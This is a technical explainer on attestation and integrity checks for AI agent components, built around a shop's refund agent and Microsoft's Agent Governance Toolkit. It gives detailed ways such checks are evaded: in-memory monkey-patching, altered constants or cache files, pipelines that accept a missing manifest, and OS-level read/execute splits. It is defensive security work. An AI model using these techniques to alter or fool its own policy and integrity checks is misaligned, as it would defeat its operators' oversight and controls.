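# Software-Based and Hardware-Backed Attestation for Verifying the Integrity of AI Agent Components

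## What an integrity check of an AI agent has to establish

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to decide what to do and other software to do it. The program reads a request, takes an action, feeds the result back to the model and repeats until it completes the task. Companies use agents to write code, file expense claims and answer customers, often with no person watching each step. An integrity check tests whether an agent's parts are the ones its operator approved. *Attestation* means giving another party evidence of what software a system is running, so that party can decide whether to send the system data or act on its requests.

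Engineers developed software-based and hardware-backed attestation for servers, phones and small connected devices before there were AI agents. An agent has more parts that an attacker might want to alter than most of those systems do. Some of these parts are plain text, and some belong to other companies.

### The parts of an agent

Suppose an online shop uses a customer-service agent that can look up orders, answer questions and issue refunds. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, a manual for developers, describes a similar order-management agent with one tool for tracking an order and another for starting a refund. The guide names three core components of an agent (model, tools and instructions) and lists large refunds among the high-risk actions that should go to a human until the agent has proved reliable. The shop follows that advice with a short piece of policy code that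 holds any refund above $100 for a member of staff.

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* divides an agent differently, into a model, a harness of instructions and guardrails, tools, and the environment they run in, and stresses that behaviour depends on all four. An integrity check needs a finer division. An *agent component* is any part that changes what the agent does when it is altered. The refund agent has at least six.

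| Component | In the refund agent | What an alteration could do |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained weights that produce each decision | Shift which refund requests the agent grants, while its replies look normal |
| System prompt | Standing instructions, including the refund rules | Direct the agent to approve every request from one account |
| Tool code | The function that sends a refund to the payment service | Pay the money to someone else, or pay it twice |
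| Policy code | The rule that holds refunds above $100 | Raise the limit or remove it |
| Runtime | The Python interpreter and its libraries | Make unaltered tool and policy code do something different |
| Operating system | The kernel and services underneath | Give the runtime other files than the ones an inspector sees |

Few of these alterations would show up reliably in ordinary use. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, simulated agents that handle student records and tampered with them in several ways, running most attacks 75 times across five models. Without an integrity check, a poisoned web-search tool failed in 79% of trials because the model refused to comply, and an altered system prompt failed in 27%. Replacing the agent's model succeeded every time, because the substitute did the job and nothing in its output revealed the swap. Comparing the model,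 tool and prompt with the approved versions stopped all three attacks in every trial. The five models were small or old (GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku among them), so the refusal rates are a poor guide to current systems. The model-swap result is more robust because it did not depend on refusals.

An agent's integrity is harder to check when different parties control its components. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical cloud deployment in which one company hosts the machine, another controls the model, others run the tools, and the application's owner supplies only the code and the data. The owner can inspect its own prompt file but not model weights that never leave the provider's servers. The provider's published description of the model, known as a "model card", is not enough to verify them, because it carries no cryptographic guarantee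 that the deployed model matches it, as *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) notes.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length into a short, fixed-length string. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. The same input always gives the same output, and changing one character of the system prompt gives an output that looks unrelated. Finding a second input with the same SHA-256 hash by trial and error would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts, which is infeasible, so the hash in practice identifies the exact content.

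The hash of a component, taken for this purpose, is its *measurement*. The measurement that the approved version should have is the *reference value*, and a *manifest* is a file that lists components with their reference values. The check is then a test for equality:

H(component) = reference value

Hashing a component's content matters because a comparison by name alone would miss an edit that rewrote a function and kept its name. The prototype that Nguyen and Husain tested hashes the system prompt but identifies a tool by its module and function name.

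Computing a hash requires no secret, so anyone can do it. An attacker who rewrites the refund tool can hash the new version and put the result in the manifest, so that the file and the manifest still match.

A digital signature closes that particular gap with a pair of keys. The holder of the private key computes a signature over a message, and anyone with the matching public key can test it:

s = Sign(private key, message)

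Verify(public key, message, s) = true or false

Only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature for a changed message. If the shop's release engineer signs the manifest on a separate computer, an attacker on the agent's server can still recompute every hash but cannot produce a valid signature for an altered manifest. This protection fails if the attacker gains access to the private key, replaces the public key, or replaces the code that checks the signature. The first risk is one reason to keep the private key in a hardware security module, a device that uses keys without releasing them.

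A valid signature shows which key signed a message, but not whether the message is true. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, applies this point to signed records of an agent's actions. If someone secretly switches the agent to a different model, the agent's software still holds the key, so it can keep producing well-formed, correctly signed records that describe the system as it was before the switch.

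### Who measures, who judges, who acts

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), published as RFC 9334 by the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, provides a common vocabulary for attestation. It defines three main roles. An *attester* produces evidence about itself. A *verifier* judges that evidence against reference values and a policy. A *relying party* uses the verdict to decide what the attester may do.

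In the shop, the attester is the server that runs the refund agent, and the relying party is the payment service. The verifier could be a small service that the security team runs on another machine. Before the first refund of the day, the verifier sends the agent's server a *nonce*, a fresh random number. The server returns its measurements and the nonce under one signature. The verifier checks the signature, confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the measurements with the manifest. It then sends its verdict to the payment service, which pays out only if the verdict is good.

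Birkholz and colleagues also distinguish, within the attester, the environment that takes the measurements from the environment being measured. They require enough isolation that the measured software cannot tamper with the measuring software or forge evidence about itself. Normally each layer of a machine measures the next one up. Boot code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the kernel, and the kernel can then measure an application. The chain starts at the *root of trust*, a component that the verifier must trust without checking, usually because a manufacturer vouches for it.

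In the simplest arrangement, a start-up script on the agent's server hashes the agent's files, compares the results with a manifest in the same folder and prints "integrity verified". The same software takes the measurements, evaluates them and acts on the result. The script will detect a half-finished update, or changes made by an intruder who did not know about it. Its output is worthless as evidence if an attacker can edit the script, because the edited version can print the same line without hashing anything. RFC 9334 allows one system to hold several roles, on condition that implementers work out whether their security assumptions still hold when the roles are not separated, and in this arrangement they do not.

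Moving the verifier to another machine has limited benefit if the host being checked still produces the evidence. Nguyen and Husain released a software package in which the organisation that receives a request checks a signed report of the caller's model, tools and prompt. That organisation is both verifier and relying party, so the caller controls neither role. But the caller's host still writes the report, and Nguyen and Husain concede that the receiver cannot detect a false report from a compromised host. *Hardware-backed attestation* addresses this weakness by having protected hardware sign the evidence with a key that the system's own software cannot read or rewrite. A Trusted Platform Module, for example, signs a report of recorded measurements in this way.

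### Five attacker positions

Whether a check is good enough depends on what the attacker already controls.

1. *The attacker can change stored files.* A poisoned update or a stolen deployment password is enough. The attacker rewrites the refund tool on disk and waits for the agent to restart.
2. *The attacker can run code inside the agent's process.* A malicious library is one way in. Such code shares memory with the policy code and can lift the $100 limit after start-up, leaving every file on disk intact.
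3. *The attacker has administrator rights on the machine.* This is the *attacker with system access*, who can alter the files, the running processes and the programs that staff would use to look for changes. The attacker may itself be a program: an agent that its operator runs with administrator rights is already in this position.
4. *The attacker controls the firmware or the hypervisor.* Firmware runs before the operating system starts, and a hypervisor runs the virtual machines on a shared host. From there an attacker can read and change an ordinary virtual machine from outside, where its own administrator has no view. A cloud provider's staff, or someone who has broken into the provider, could hold this position.
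5. *The attacker has physical access.* This attacker can tap the wiring between chips, open the chips or replace parts.

The list runs roughly from less control to more, though not strictly. Somebody who steals the server does not thereby learn the administrator's password.

A customer who hides instructions to the agent in a complaint holds none of these positions. This attack, called *prompt injection*, works through what the model reads and leaves every component as approved. It can lead to code execution if the agent has a tool that runs code.

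Published designs usually cover only part of this list, and it is useful to know which part. Bodea and colleagues defend against an adversary who controls the hypervisor, the host operating system and the storage, but they exclude physical attacks. Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm (2020) report in their review, *Remote Attestation*, that most attestation protocols also exclude physical attackers because a protocol cannot defend against them. Special hardware can provide some protection. RFC 9334 describes a range of protection from ordinary process isolation by the operating system to chips that resist being cut open or having their power supply disturbed. A supplier's promise that an agent is safe "even from the cloud provider" may therefore cover the provider's software but not a physical attack by a technician in the data centre.

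### Two meanings of "software-based attestation"

The phrase can mislead anyone who searches the literature. In everyday engineering it tends to mean the start-up script above, in which software hashes itself and reports the result. A clearer name for that is a *software-based check*, in which software on the system under examination produces both the measurement and the report without using protected hardware.

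In academic papers, "software-based attestation" refers to schemes such as SWATT and Pioneer. The verifier sends a challenge, and the device computes a checksum over its own memory, reading it in a pseudo-random order that depends on the challenge. The verifier checks both the checksum and how long the device took to return it. To produce the correct checksum, malware has to redirect each read of an altered location to a clean copy, which takes extra instructions and causes a delay the verifier can detect.

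This offers some protection against an attacker who controls all the software, but only under certain assumptions. The device's timing must be consistent, and it must have no outside help while it computes. The checksum code must also be so close to optimal that no attacker can write a faster version and use the time saved to hide tampering. *ASSURED* (2018), a design for secure updates of embedded devices, concludes that the timing assumptions hold only over a direct, one-hop connection and that the method is unsuitable over the internet. *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (2025) calls SWATT and Pioneer largely heuristic, with no proven limit on how much work an attacker could conceal, though it proposes its own timing-based scheme, so its criticism of earlier ones may be biased. The distance problem alone rules out the method for the refund agent, which runs on a shared cloud machine reached over a network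 whose delays vary by far more than the time taken by a few extra instructions.

### Approved, unaltered, well behaved

A request to "verify the agent" usually means checking three things: that each component is the approved one, that it stays unaltered while it runs, and that the agent behaves well. Attestation establishes the first if the measurements are sound and the reference values are trustworthy, but it establishes the second only in part.

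Running software can change in the gap between check and use. A measurement describes a component at the moment of measuring, usually when it loads, and code inside the process can change the component a second later. Banks and colleagues recommend nonces against attackers who record a good answer and replay it after infecting the device. A nonce prevents the replay of an old signed report, but RFC 9334 notes that the system may have collected the measurements in a new report long before the nonce arrived. Measuring more often narrows the gap but does not close it. Many agents widen it again because they can connect to new tools in the middle of a task. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) observes that an agent can pass hardware attestation and then silently acquire tools. If the shop's manifest lists two tools and the agent adds a third at noon, the morning's attestation does not cover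 the third.

An integrity check is not designed to establish how a component will behave. Bodea and colleagues explicitly assume that a validated component behaves according to its measurement. This assumption is nearly a truism for a sorting routine but a large one for a language model, since the same weights can give different outputs for the same input. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. Some researchers also use "attestation" for checks on conduct. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes a system that attests whether an agent's observed actions stay within limits derived from its authorised job. Monitoring actions in this way requires different evidence from a hash.

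An agent can pass an integrity check and still misbehave, as Nguyen and Husain's results show. Checking the model, tools and prompt cut the success rate of model swaps from 100% to zero. The same checks did not help against prompt injection, with agents resisting in 51% of trials with no defences and 52% with all of them switched on. Resistance ranged from 0% to 93% across individual models. Every component in those trials was the approved one. Similarly, if a refund agent's approved system prompt contained a badly worded refund rule, the prompt's hash would match the manifest every morning while the agent kept paying out the wrong refunds.

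## Checking an agent by hashing its files and bytecode

The simplest integrity check for an agent is to record a hash of each component while the operator still trusts it, then hash the component again later and compare the two. It needs no special hardware, and a developer can write a basic version in an afternoon.

### From a list of files to a verdict

The first step is to choose what to measure. For the online shop's refund agent, the obvious choices are the refund tool, the policy code and the system prompt. The libraries that the policy code imports and the configuration files that set its limits should also be measured, because a change to either can alter a decision even if the policy code stays the same.

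Next, the shop's release engineer computes the reference values in a known-good state, right after a build from reviewed source code on a clean machine. If the engineer hashed the live server instead, the approved version would include any changes an intruder had already made. Even trivial differences change a hash. For example, Git, the version-control program, can convert line endings when it copies a file to a Windows machine, which gives the file a new hash although nobody edited a word.

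The engineer stores the hashes in a manifest, ideally one the agent can read but not write. The check recomputes every hash and compares it with the manifest at deployment, before the agent starts, and at intervals while it runs. It should fail if a listed file is missing or an unlisted file has appeared. Python imports the first module with the right name on its search path, so a new file in an earlier folder can be loaded instead of an approved file that hasn't changed.

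### Microsoft's IntegrityVerifier

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) announced on 2 April, includes a published example of this procedure. The toolkit is a set of open-source libraries that sit between an agent and its tools and block actions that the operator's policies forbid. Its `IntegrityVerifier` class checks the toolkit's own code. Microsoft's *Tutorial 18 — Compliance Verification & Attestation* explains that this is because someone could rewrite the function `PolicyEngine.evaluate()` to return "allow" every time, which would leave the policies in place but without effect.

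The class hashes the source files of 15 modules with SHA-256. Four deal with intercepting and escalating an agent's actions, six with policy, auditing and compliance, three with agents' identities, and two with records of which agents to trust. It also hashes the bytecode of four functions, which decide whether to allow an action, settle conflicts between policies, add entries to the audit log, and check whether another agent's credentials are valid. One command writes all the hashes to a manifest, `integrity.json`, and another checks the current files and bytecode against it.

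Bytecode is hashed too because a running Python program can differ from its source files. When Python imports a module, it compiles the source into bytecode and keeps the result in memory, so later edits to the source file don't affect the running process. Python also lets any code in the process assign a new function to an existing name, which is called monkey-patching. If a malicious library replaces `PolicyEngine.evaluate` this way, the source file doesn't change and its hash still matches. Hashing the function's bytecode in memory can expose the replacement.

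Cache files create a similar gap. Python saves compiled bytecode on disk and, by default, reuses it if the source file's size and modification time match those recorded in the cache file. Someone with write access to the cache can therefore change the code that runs without changing the source files, and a check of the source files alone would miss it. An operator can close the gap by listing the cache files in the manifest, deleting them before the agent starts, or hashing the loaded functions.

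File and function results are most informative together. In the tutorial's sample of a failed check, the policy module's file does not match, but all four functions pass, including `PolicyEngine.evaluate`, which that file defines. The edit must be outside that function, in a part of it that the hash does not cover, or too recent for the process to have loaded.

| Source files | Functions | Likely explanations |
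|---|---|---|
| All match | All match | Nothing that the hashes cover has changed |
| One differs | All match | An edit elsewhere in the file, new line endings, or an edit after the process loaded the module |
| All match | One differs | A replacement in memory, an altered cache file, or a monitoring tool that wraps the function |
| All match | All differ | A different Python version or different compiler settings |
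| Several differ | Several differ | A new release of the toolkit, or edits to the functions themselves |

The function check can detect monkey-patching only if it runs inside the agent's process. Microsoft also provides a command-line version, `agt integrity`, for deployment pipelines. This command starts a separate process that imports and hashes its own fresh copy of each module. It can find an altered file or cache, but it can't detect a function that a library replaced in the agent's memory because it has no access to that memory.

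### What a function's hash can leave out

Microsoft's tutorial says the function hashes cover the compiled code that runs, but it doesn't specify which parts of a function are hashed, and that choice makes a large difference.

A Python function keeps most of its content in a *code object*, which holds the instructions, a table of constants, a table of names and some bookkeeping. The instructions refer to constants and names by their position in the tables. Two functions that approve refunds show the consequence:

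```python
def approve_a(amount):
    return amount <= 500

def approve_b(amount):
    return amount <= 50_000
```

Both functions compile to the same steps: load the amount, load the constant at a certain position, compare the two and return the answer. Their `co_code` attributes, which hold the instructions, are identical byte for byte. The limit is in `co_consts`, the table of constants, which contains 500 for one function and 50,000 for the other. A check that hashes only `co_code` will still pass if someone raises the refund limit a hundredfold in memory.

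A developer who tests for this problem with small numbers may wrongly conclude that the hash detects changed constants. Since version 3.14, Python has written whole numbers from 0 to 255 directly into the instructions, so raising a limit from 100 to 200 changes `co_code` on that version, but raising it from 500 to 50,000 does not. Hashing the two functions above with the verifier's own routine would show whether it includes constants.

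Hashing the whole code object covers constants and names, but some values that affect a function are stored elsewhere. Python keeps default arguments on the function object. If the shop's developer writes `def approve(amount, limit=500)`, code in the same process can replace the default without altering the code object. If the limit is in a module-level variable instead, the code object contains only the variable's name, and the function looks up the value when it runs.

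| Change in memory | Where Python keeps the value | Hash of instructions only | Hash of the whole code object |
|---|---|---|---|
| `<=` becomes `>=` | Instructions | Detects | Detects |
| Limit in the function body rises from 500 to 50,000 | Table of constants | Misses | Detects |
| A call to `gateway.hold` becomes `gateway.pay` | Table of names | Misses | Detects |
| Default argument rises from 500 to 50,000 | Function object | Misses | Misses |
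| Module-level variable `REFUND_LIMIT` rises | Module's namespace | Misses | Misses |
| A helper function gets new code | The helper's own code object | Misses | Misses |

A hash of the source file would detect any of the six changes if someone made it by editing the file, but not if they made it only in memory.

A more complete function hash therefore covers the instructions, constants, names, argument counts, flags, and the table that assigns errors to their handlers, which Python has stored separately since version 3.11. It also covers the default arguments and any variables the function captured from surrounding code. Module-level variables and helper functions need their own entries. For a safety limit, it is often simpler to compare the current value with the approved number.

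Compiled extensions have no bytecode to hash. Developers write many Python libraries in C or Rust for speed, and the interpreter loads these as machine code from a shared library file. The functions in such a file have no code object, so this method can only hash the file itself. The same is true of the Python interpreter and of the SHA-256 routine in Python's standard library, so the bytecode check cannot cover the code that computes its hashes.

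### False alarms after an upgrade

Python's developers treat bytecode as an internal detail and change it between versions. If the shop generates its manifest under Python 3.11 and then moves to 3.12, the source files will still match, but the bytecode hashes of unaltered functions may not. Starting Python with its optimisation option also changes the hash of any function that contains an assertion, because the compiler leaves assertions out. Monitoring tools that wrap functions to time them will also make the check fail.

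Other causes come from how the check turns a function into bytes. A function defined inside another is stored among the outer function's constants, and its printed form includes a memory address, so a check that hashes the printed constants can produce a different hash after every restart. File paths and line numbers also differ harmlessly between installations, so a hash should leave them out. Recent versions of Python rewrite heavily used instructions in memory to speed them up, but this doesn't affect a check that reads `co_code`, which returns the original instructions.

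Developers of function-hashing tools have handled the problem in different ways. Trading Strategy's *hash_function*, part of a library for automated trading, comes with a warning that its result may differ between environments. By default, it keeps only eight hexadecimal characters of the hash. That is enough to detect an accidental change but not a deliberate one, because an ordinary computer can make the about 4.3 billion attempts an attacker would need to find altered code with the same short hash.

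PyCodeHash's *Detecting code changes in Python function* describes a method that uses source code instead of bytecode. It parses the source, strips comments and formatting, writes the code back in a standard form and hashes that. The hash is meant to be the same on every platform, so this is a good way to detect whether a developer changed a function's logic. But the interpreter executes bytecode, which may come from a cache file, and altering that file would not change the hash.

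Upgrades to the software being checked also cause mismatches. The consultancy Rubinlake's assessment, *Agent Governance Toolkit*, reports that version 4.0.0 of Microsoft's toolkit merged 45 Python packages into five. A manifest made before such a large reorganisation is unlikely to match afterwards.

Operators can handle upgrades by keeping a separate manifest for each combination of software release and Python version, and generating it on the build machine as part of the upgrade. Regenerating the manifest on the server that reported the mismatch is dangerous, because a function replaced by an intruder causes the same mismatch as one compiled by a newer Python, and both would pass a check against the new manifest.

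### How a check can pass without comparing anything

If a developer creates `IntegrityVerifier` without naming a manifest, it checks only that the 15 modules can be imported and that their files exist, then returns a pass without comparing any hashes. Microsoft documents this as a quick test that the installation worked, but in a log the result can look like a successful integrity check. The command-line version is stricter in that it exits with an error if someone names a manifest that does not exist.

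The tutorial's longest example, a complete pipeline that checks an agent before promoting it from experimental to beta status, has a more serious flaw. If the pipeline finds `integrity.json`, it compares the hashes and stops on a mismatch. If the file is missing, it prints a warning, generates a new manifest from whatever is installed, records the integrity check as successful and continues. The sample output shows the missing-file case and ends with the promotion approved.

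An attacker who can delete the manifest could therefore get altered code accepted as the new baseline. Even without an attacker, if the shop builds a fresh container for each deployment and forgets to include the manifest, the pipeline will create a new baseline every time and never compare anything. Amazon's SageMaker library, which checks a stored Python object against a SHA-256 hash before using it, raises an error if the file with the expected hash is missing. An agent's pipeline should do the same, and generating a manifest should be a separate step that a person approves.

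The pipeline ends by saving an attestation record for auditors. Microsoft calls this record signed, but the tutorial's sample contains a SHA-256 hash and no signature. Someone who changes "passed" from false to true can therefore recompute the hash to match. A copy of the hash stored elsewhere would reveal the edit, unless the attacker can change that copy too.

In its basic mode, the record shows only whether Python can import ten security components, which is less than an auditor might assume. The "supply chain integrity" component is `IntegrityVerifier` itself, so it counts as present even if nobody has ever run it. An agent with nine of the ten components earns an A, and the tutorial's sample deployment gate blocks only grades D and F. That gate would therefore clear an agent missing only the component that resolves policy conflicts, although the separate `agt verify` command would exit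 with an error.

Even a genuine match of all 15 modules does not show that the toolkit is enforcing anything, because the operator's policy files are not on the list. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* warns that the toolkit allows every action if no policies are loaded. In its example, a developer adds the toolkit to an agent but forgets the policy files, and the dashboard still shows the agent as "governed". The remedy is to hash the policy files along with the code and to run the toolkit in strict mode, which denies anything that a rule does not explicitly allow. Before saving a policy file to a shared repository, developers can also run a Microsoft check for missing fields and invalid operators, which a hash cannot detect.

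### The Agent Trust Infrastructure checks

The prototype that Nguyen and Husain built for their Agent Trust Infrastructure checks mostly different components from Microsoft's verifier, which measures the code that enforces policy. The prototype checks the model, one tool and the system prompt against values recorded when the agent was set up. It does this just before the program calls the model, so a mismatch stops the request before the agent can act on it.

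The tool check compares only names, so the poisoned search tool it caught in the experiment must have come from a function or module with a different name. The check's success in those trials therefore does not show that it would catch someone changing a refund tool's limit from 500 to 50,000 without renaming the tool. Two of the tested models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, run on their developers' servers and have no public weights, so the model check cannot have hashed their weights.

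Nguyen and Husain say they do not measure binaries, containers or the host, which have no equivalent in their simulation. The checks run in the same process as the agent and produce no signed report. They argue that a signature would add nothing there, because no separate, untrusted party produces the measurements. That reasoning holds for the simulation, where one program performs every role, but not for a deployment where another company must rely on the result.

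The prototype also checks only once, when a request first arrives. If the first agent passes the request to others, the prototype does not check them. Checking more often would add little time. Comparing the model and tool took 0.2 microseconds, excluding the time to hash the prompt. All the prototype's security checks on one request took about 174 microseconds, while a typical call to a model takes a second or more.

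For the refund agent, the two designs would complement each other, but neither hashes the body of the refund tool, the libraries it imports or the Python interpreter. In October 2026, Nguyen and Husain examined several open-source tools, including Microsoft's, and found no way for an outside organisation to see the results of a check on an agent's model or tools.

### Signing the manifest and the model

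Signing a manifest stops an intruder on the server from rewriting it and lets the reference values come from the party that built the software. If the shop generates its own manifest after installing a package that someone altered on the way, the altered version becomes the baseline. With a manifest that the publisher signed at build time, the shop can compare the package with what the publisher meant to release.

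Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* describes how the toolkit uses signatures in its own supply chain. Each release is signed with Ed25519, a widely used signature algorithm. Before installing a plug-in, the toolkit checks its signature against a set of trusted keys and rejects the plug-in if the signature is missing or wrong. GitHub, which hosts the code, also issues a signed statement that ties each release to a list of its software components and to the official build process. This statement helps protect against a substitute package built elsewhere, but not against malicious code that was already in the official repository when the build began.

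An old signature remains valid after a newer version comes out. Someone who can write to the server could restore last year's refund tool and its signed manifest, bringing back a bug that the shop has since fixed. The files would match the manifest, and the signature would be valid. To prevent this, the engineer includes a version number in the signed manifest, and the verifier keeps its own record of the lowest version it will accept.

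Model signing applies the same method to larger files. The publisher hashes every file in the model's folder, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. A large model's weights may be spread over dozens of files, and separate hashes let a server check several files at once and report which one differs. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. Hashing it at 1.5 gigabytes a second takes about a minute and a half. That is reasonable when the model loads, but too slow to repeat before every refund.

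The signature has to cover the small files that come with the model as well as the weights. These usually include a tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers the model processes, and often a template that combines the system prompt and the customer's message into one input. Changing either can alter the agent's behaviour even if the weights stay the same. If the shop fine-tunes the model on its refund records or compresses it to save memory, the resulting files have new hashes and the publisher's signature no longer applies. The shop must then sign the new version itself, and anyone who relies on that signature is trusting the shop's account of where the model came from.

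A signature on a model identifies who released it, but a publisher can sign a model that contains a hidden flaw or a deliberate backdoor. Someone could also change the files after the signature is checked on arrival, so the server should check it again as it loads them.

### What these checks catch

All of these checks run as ordinary software beside the agent, so an administrator on the machine can defeat them. One of the toolkit's developers acknowledged in the abstract of a CC Summit talk (2026) that every software control disappears if someone compromises the runtime. Linux can record file measurements in a TPM, where the Python process cannot overwrite them.

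File hashes work well for catching accidental changes. For example, a developer might raise the refund limit to test a large order and forget to restore it, or a deployment might stop halfway and leave the new refund tool next to the old policy code. Nobody is trying to defeat the check in either case, so it only has to run and compare the files against a correct manifest.

Hashes are equally good at finding drift, the gradual divergence of machines that are supposed to be identical. If the shop runs the agent on ten servers and an engineer repairs one by hand, comparing each server's hashes with the common manifest will identify the changed server even months later, when nobody remembers the repair.

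These checks also detect a package that changed after its publisher signed it, and tampering by an intruder who edits a tool or policy file but leaves the verifier and its manifest unchanged. Function hashes inside the agent's process can likewise detect a malicious library that replaces a measured function without hiding the change.

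## Why bytecode hashing fails against an attacker with system access

An attacker with administrator rights on the refund agent's server can alter the agent and still have every hash check pass, because they can also change the manifest, the checking program and the operating system. They don't need to break SHA-256 by finding altered code with the approved hash.

### What a passing result depends on

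When a software-based check reports that a component is intact, the report is reliable only if five other things are in order.

1. *The reference values.* The manifest must hold the hashes of the approved components. If it holds the hashes of altered ones, the comparison succeeds anyway.
2. *The hashing code.* The checking program must read every listed component, hash it and compare the result. An altered program can print "pass" without reading anything.
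3. *The interpreter and operating system.* The checking program gets a file's contents from the operating system and a function's bytecode from Python, then hashes whatever it receives. If it receives a clean copy, the hash will be right even though different code is running.
4. *The reporting channel.* The result travels through a log file, an exit code or a network message before the payment service acts on it. Anyone who controls that path can turn a failure into a pass.
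5. *The interval between check and use.* A component can match its reference value at nine o'clock and be different when a refund request arrives a minute later.

An administrator controls all five. Hashing bytecode as well as files means the program checks more data, but the bytecode comes from the interpreter, which the administrator also controls.

Probability shows how much this matters. A pass should raise the shop's confidence only to the extent that intact servers pass more often than compromised ones:

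odds(intact, given a pass) = odds(intact) × P(pass | intact) ÷ P(pass | compromised)

Suppose an intact server always passes the check, and the shop thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that someone has compromised the server. If the likely intruder doesn't know about the check, perhaps only 1 compromised server in 20 would pass, so a pass cuts the chance of compromise to about 1 in 2,000. An attacker with administrator access can make a compromised server pass every time. A pass is then equally likely whether or not the server is compromised, so the chance of compromise stays at 1 in 100. Running the check every hour doesn't help, because each new pass also leaves the chance unchanged. A failure still deserves investigation, although an attacker this capable would rarely cause one.

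In *POWERALERT*, Fawaz, Noureddine and Sanders (2017) compare the problem to the liar's paradox, with a compromised machine declaring itself compromised. The comparison is a little strained, since they accept that an attacker has no reason to make that declaration. The practical problem is that a false report that the machine is intact looks the same as a true one. The paradox isn't needed to justify their conclusion that a checker should be independent of the machine it checks and rely on something the attacker can't exploit.

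### What each attacker can reach

A software-based check can still be worth running against attackers with less control than an administrator, because they can reach only some of the five.

| Attacker's position | Reference values | Hashing code | Interpreter and operating system | Reporting channel | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can change stored files | If the manifest is writable | If its files are writable | If their files are writable | Rarely | Yes |
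| Runs code in the agent's process | Copies in that process's memory | If the check runs in that process | Interpreter only | If that process reports the result | Yes |
| Has administrator rights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Controls the firmware or hypervisor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has physical access | If the disk is unencrypted | If the disk is unencrypted | If the disk is unencrypted | Depends on equipment | Depends on equipment |

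Someone with a stolen deployment password can usually write to the agent's folder but not to the system's Python installation. If the manifest and the checking program are in the agent's folder, this attacker can change them along with the refund tool. Moving the manifest and the checking program to a folder that only an administrator can write to is an easy and effective defence.

Malicious code inside the agent's process is harder to deal with. A check such as Microsoft's `IntegrityVerifier` can detect a replaced function only from inside that process, where a malicious library can also alter the check. The library can't alter a separate program running under another account, but an ordinary account can't normally read the agent's memory. A monitoring program with administrator rights can read that memory, and the library can't alter the program unless the attacker also has those rights.

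An agent that runs with administrator rights, perhaps to install packages, can alter all five dependencies. So can anyone who uses prompt injection to make the agent run a command. The remedy is to run the agent under an account that can't write to its own tool code, its manifest or the checking program.

Microsoft describes its Agent Governance Toolkit as "application-layer middleware" rather than operating-system kernel or hardware isolation. It recommends running the toolkit above a separate layer of containers, network policies and access controls, intended to catch escape attempts. That layer can stop an attacker inside the agent's process from becoming an administrator, but it offers little protection from someone who already administers the host.

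An attacker who controls the hypervisor or firmware can reach the same five dependencies from below the operating system. Physical attacks vary more in difficulty. Someone who removes an unencrypted disk can edit the manifest, the checking program and the interpreter before putting it back, but changing the memory of a running server takes specialised equipment.

### Repairs that stay in software

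Most of the commonly proposed fixes help against weaker attackers, but none of them stops an administrator from making the check pass.

| Repair | What it protects | What an administrator still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Signed manifest | Reference values, if another machine checks the signature | The other four |
| Read-only manifest | Reference values, against attackers without administrator rights | All five |
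| Second checker on the same server | Nothing fully, though the attacker may have two programs to alter | All five |
| Obfuscated checking code | Nothing fully, though the hashing code is harder to alter | All five |
| Remote server that receives the hash | Reference values and the final comparison | Hashing code, interpreter and operating system, what the host reports, and the interval |

An administrator can replace the public key and the signature-checking code on the agent's own server, so a signed manifest fully protects its reference values only when another machine checks the signature.

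Read-only file permissions stop the agent's account from changing the manifest, but they don't stop an administrator, who can change the permissions. Even if the manifest is on a disk that nobody can physically write to, the administrator can make the checking program use a different file.

A second program can check the first, but then something has to check the second program. More importantly, both get their data from the same operating system, so a single change there can give both false data. A better approach is to copy the server's disk and examine the copy on another machine with its own operating system, which can expose altered files that the server's operating system would hide. This can't detect a change that exists only in memory, and in the cloud the provider supplies the copy, so an attacker who controls the hypervisor could still interfere with it.

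Sending the hash to a remote server keeps the reference values and the comparison out of the administrator's control, but the host still computes the hash. A nonce forces the host to compute a fresh hash, but the administrator can still choose which copy of the code is hashed. A signing key stored on the host adds little because the administrator can use it too.

Even if the shop adopted every repair in the table, it would still depend on the server's operating system to supply the right bytes. Obfuscation is the oldest of the five, and researchers found that this dependency is its weakness.

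### Programs that check their own code

Developers of copy-protected software faced this problem long before AI agents existed, because their programs ran on computers owned by the people most likely to tamper with them. One response was self-checksumming, in which a program computes checksums over its own code as it runs. Advanced designs scattered many overlapping checks, sometimes hundreds, through the program and hid them with obfuscation. They could also make later steps depend on the checksums, so that tampering caused an unexplained failure well after the check.

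Wurster, van Oorschot and Somayaji (2005), in *A generic attack on checksumming-based software tamper resistance*, found that all these designs relied on an unstated assumption. Let D(x) be the bytes that a program gets when it reads memory address x as data, and I(x) the bytes that the processor gets when it fetches an instruction from the same address. A checksum covers D(x), but the processor executes I(x). The checksum therefore says something about the running program only if

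D(x) = I(x)

Modern processors often handle instruction fetches and data reads separately for speed, and the operating system manages both. Wurster and colleagues showed for UltraSparc and x86 processors that someone who controls the operating system can make the checksum code read the original program while the processor runs an altered one. The altered program runs at full speed, and its checksums still match. The attacker doesn't have to find the checks or understand the obfuscation, so adding more of either doesn't prevent the attack.

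The processor's separation of data from instructions doesn't directly affect Python bytecode, because the interpreter and the hash function both read bytecode as data. It does affect the interpreter's own machine code. Bytecode hashing also works only if the function that the checking code inspects is the one that the interpreter executes. The hash doesn't enforce this, and an administrator can replace the interpreter.

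Wurster and colleagues observed that the approaches without this weakness relied on additional hardware or a trusted outside party. Research on response time used a trusted outside party.

### Response time as evidence

SWATT and Pioneer give the outside party a clock, so that tampering shows up as a delay.

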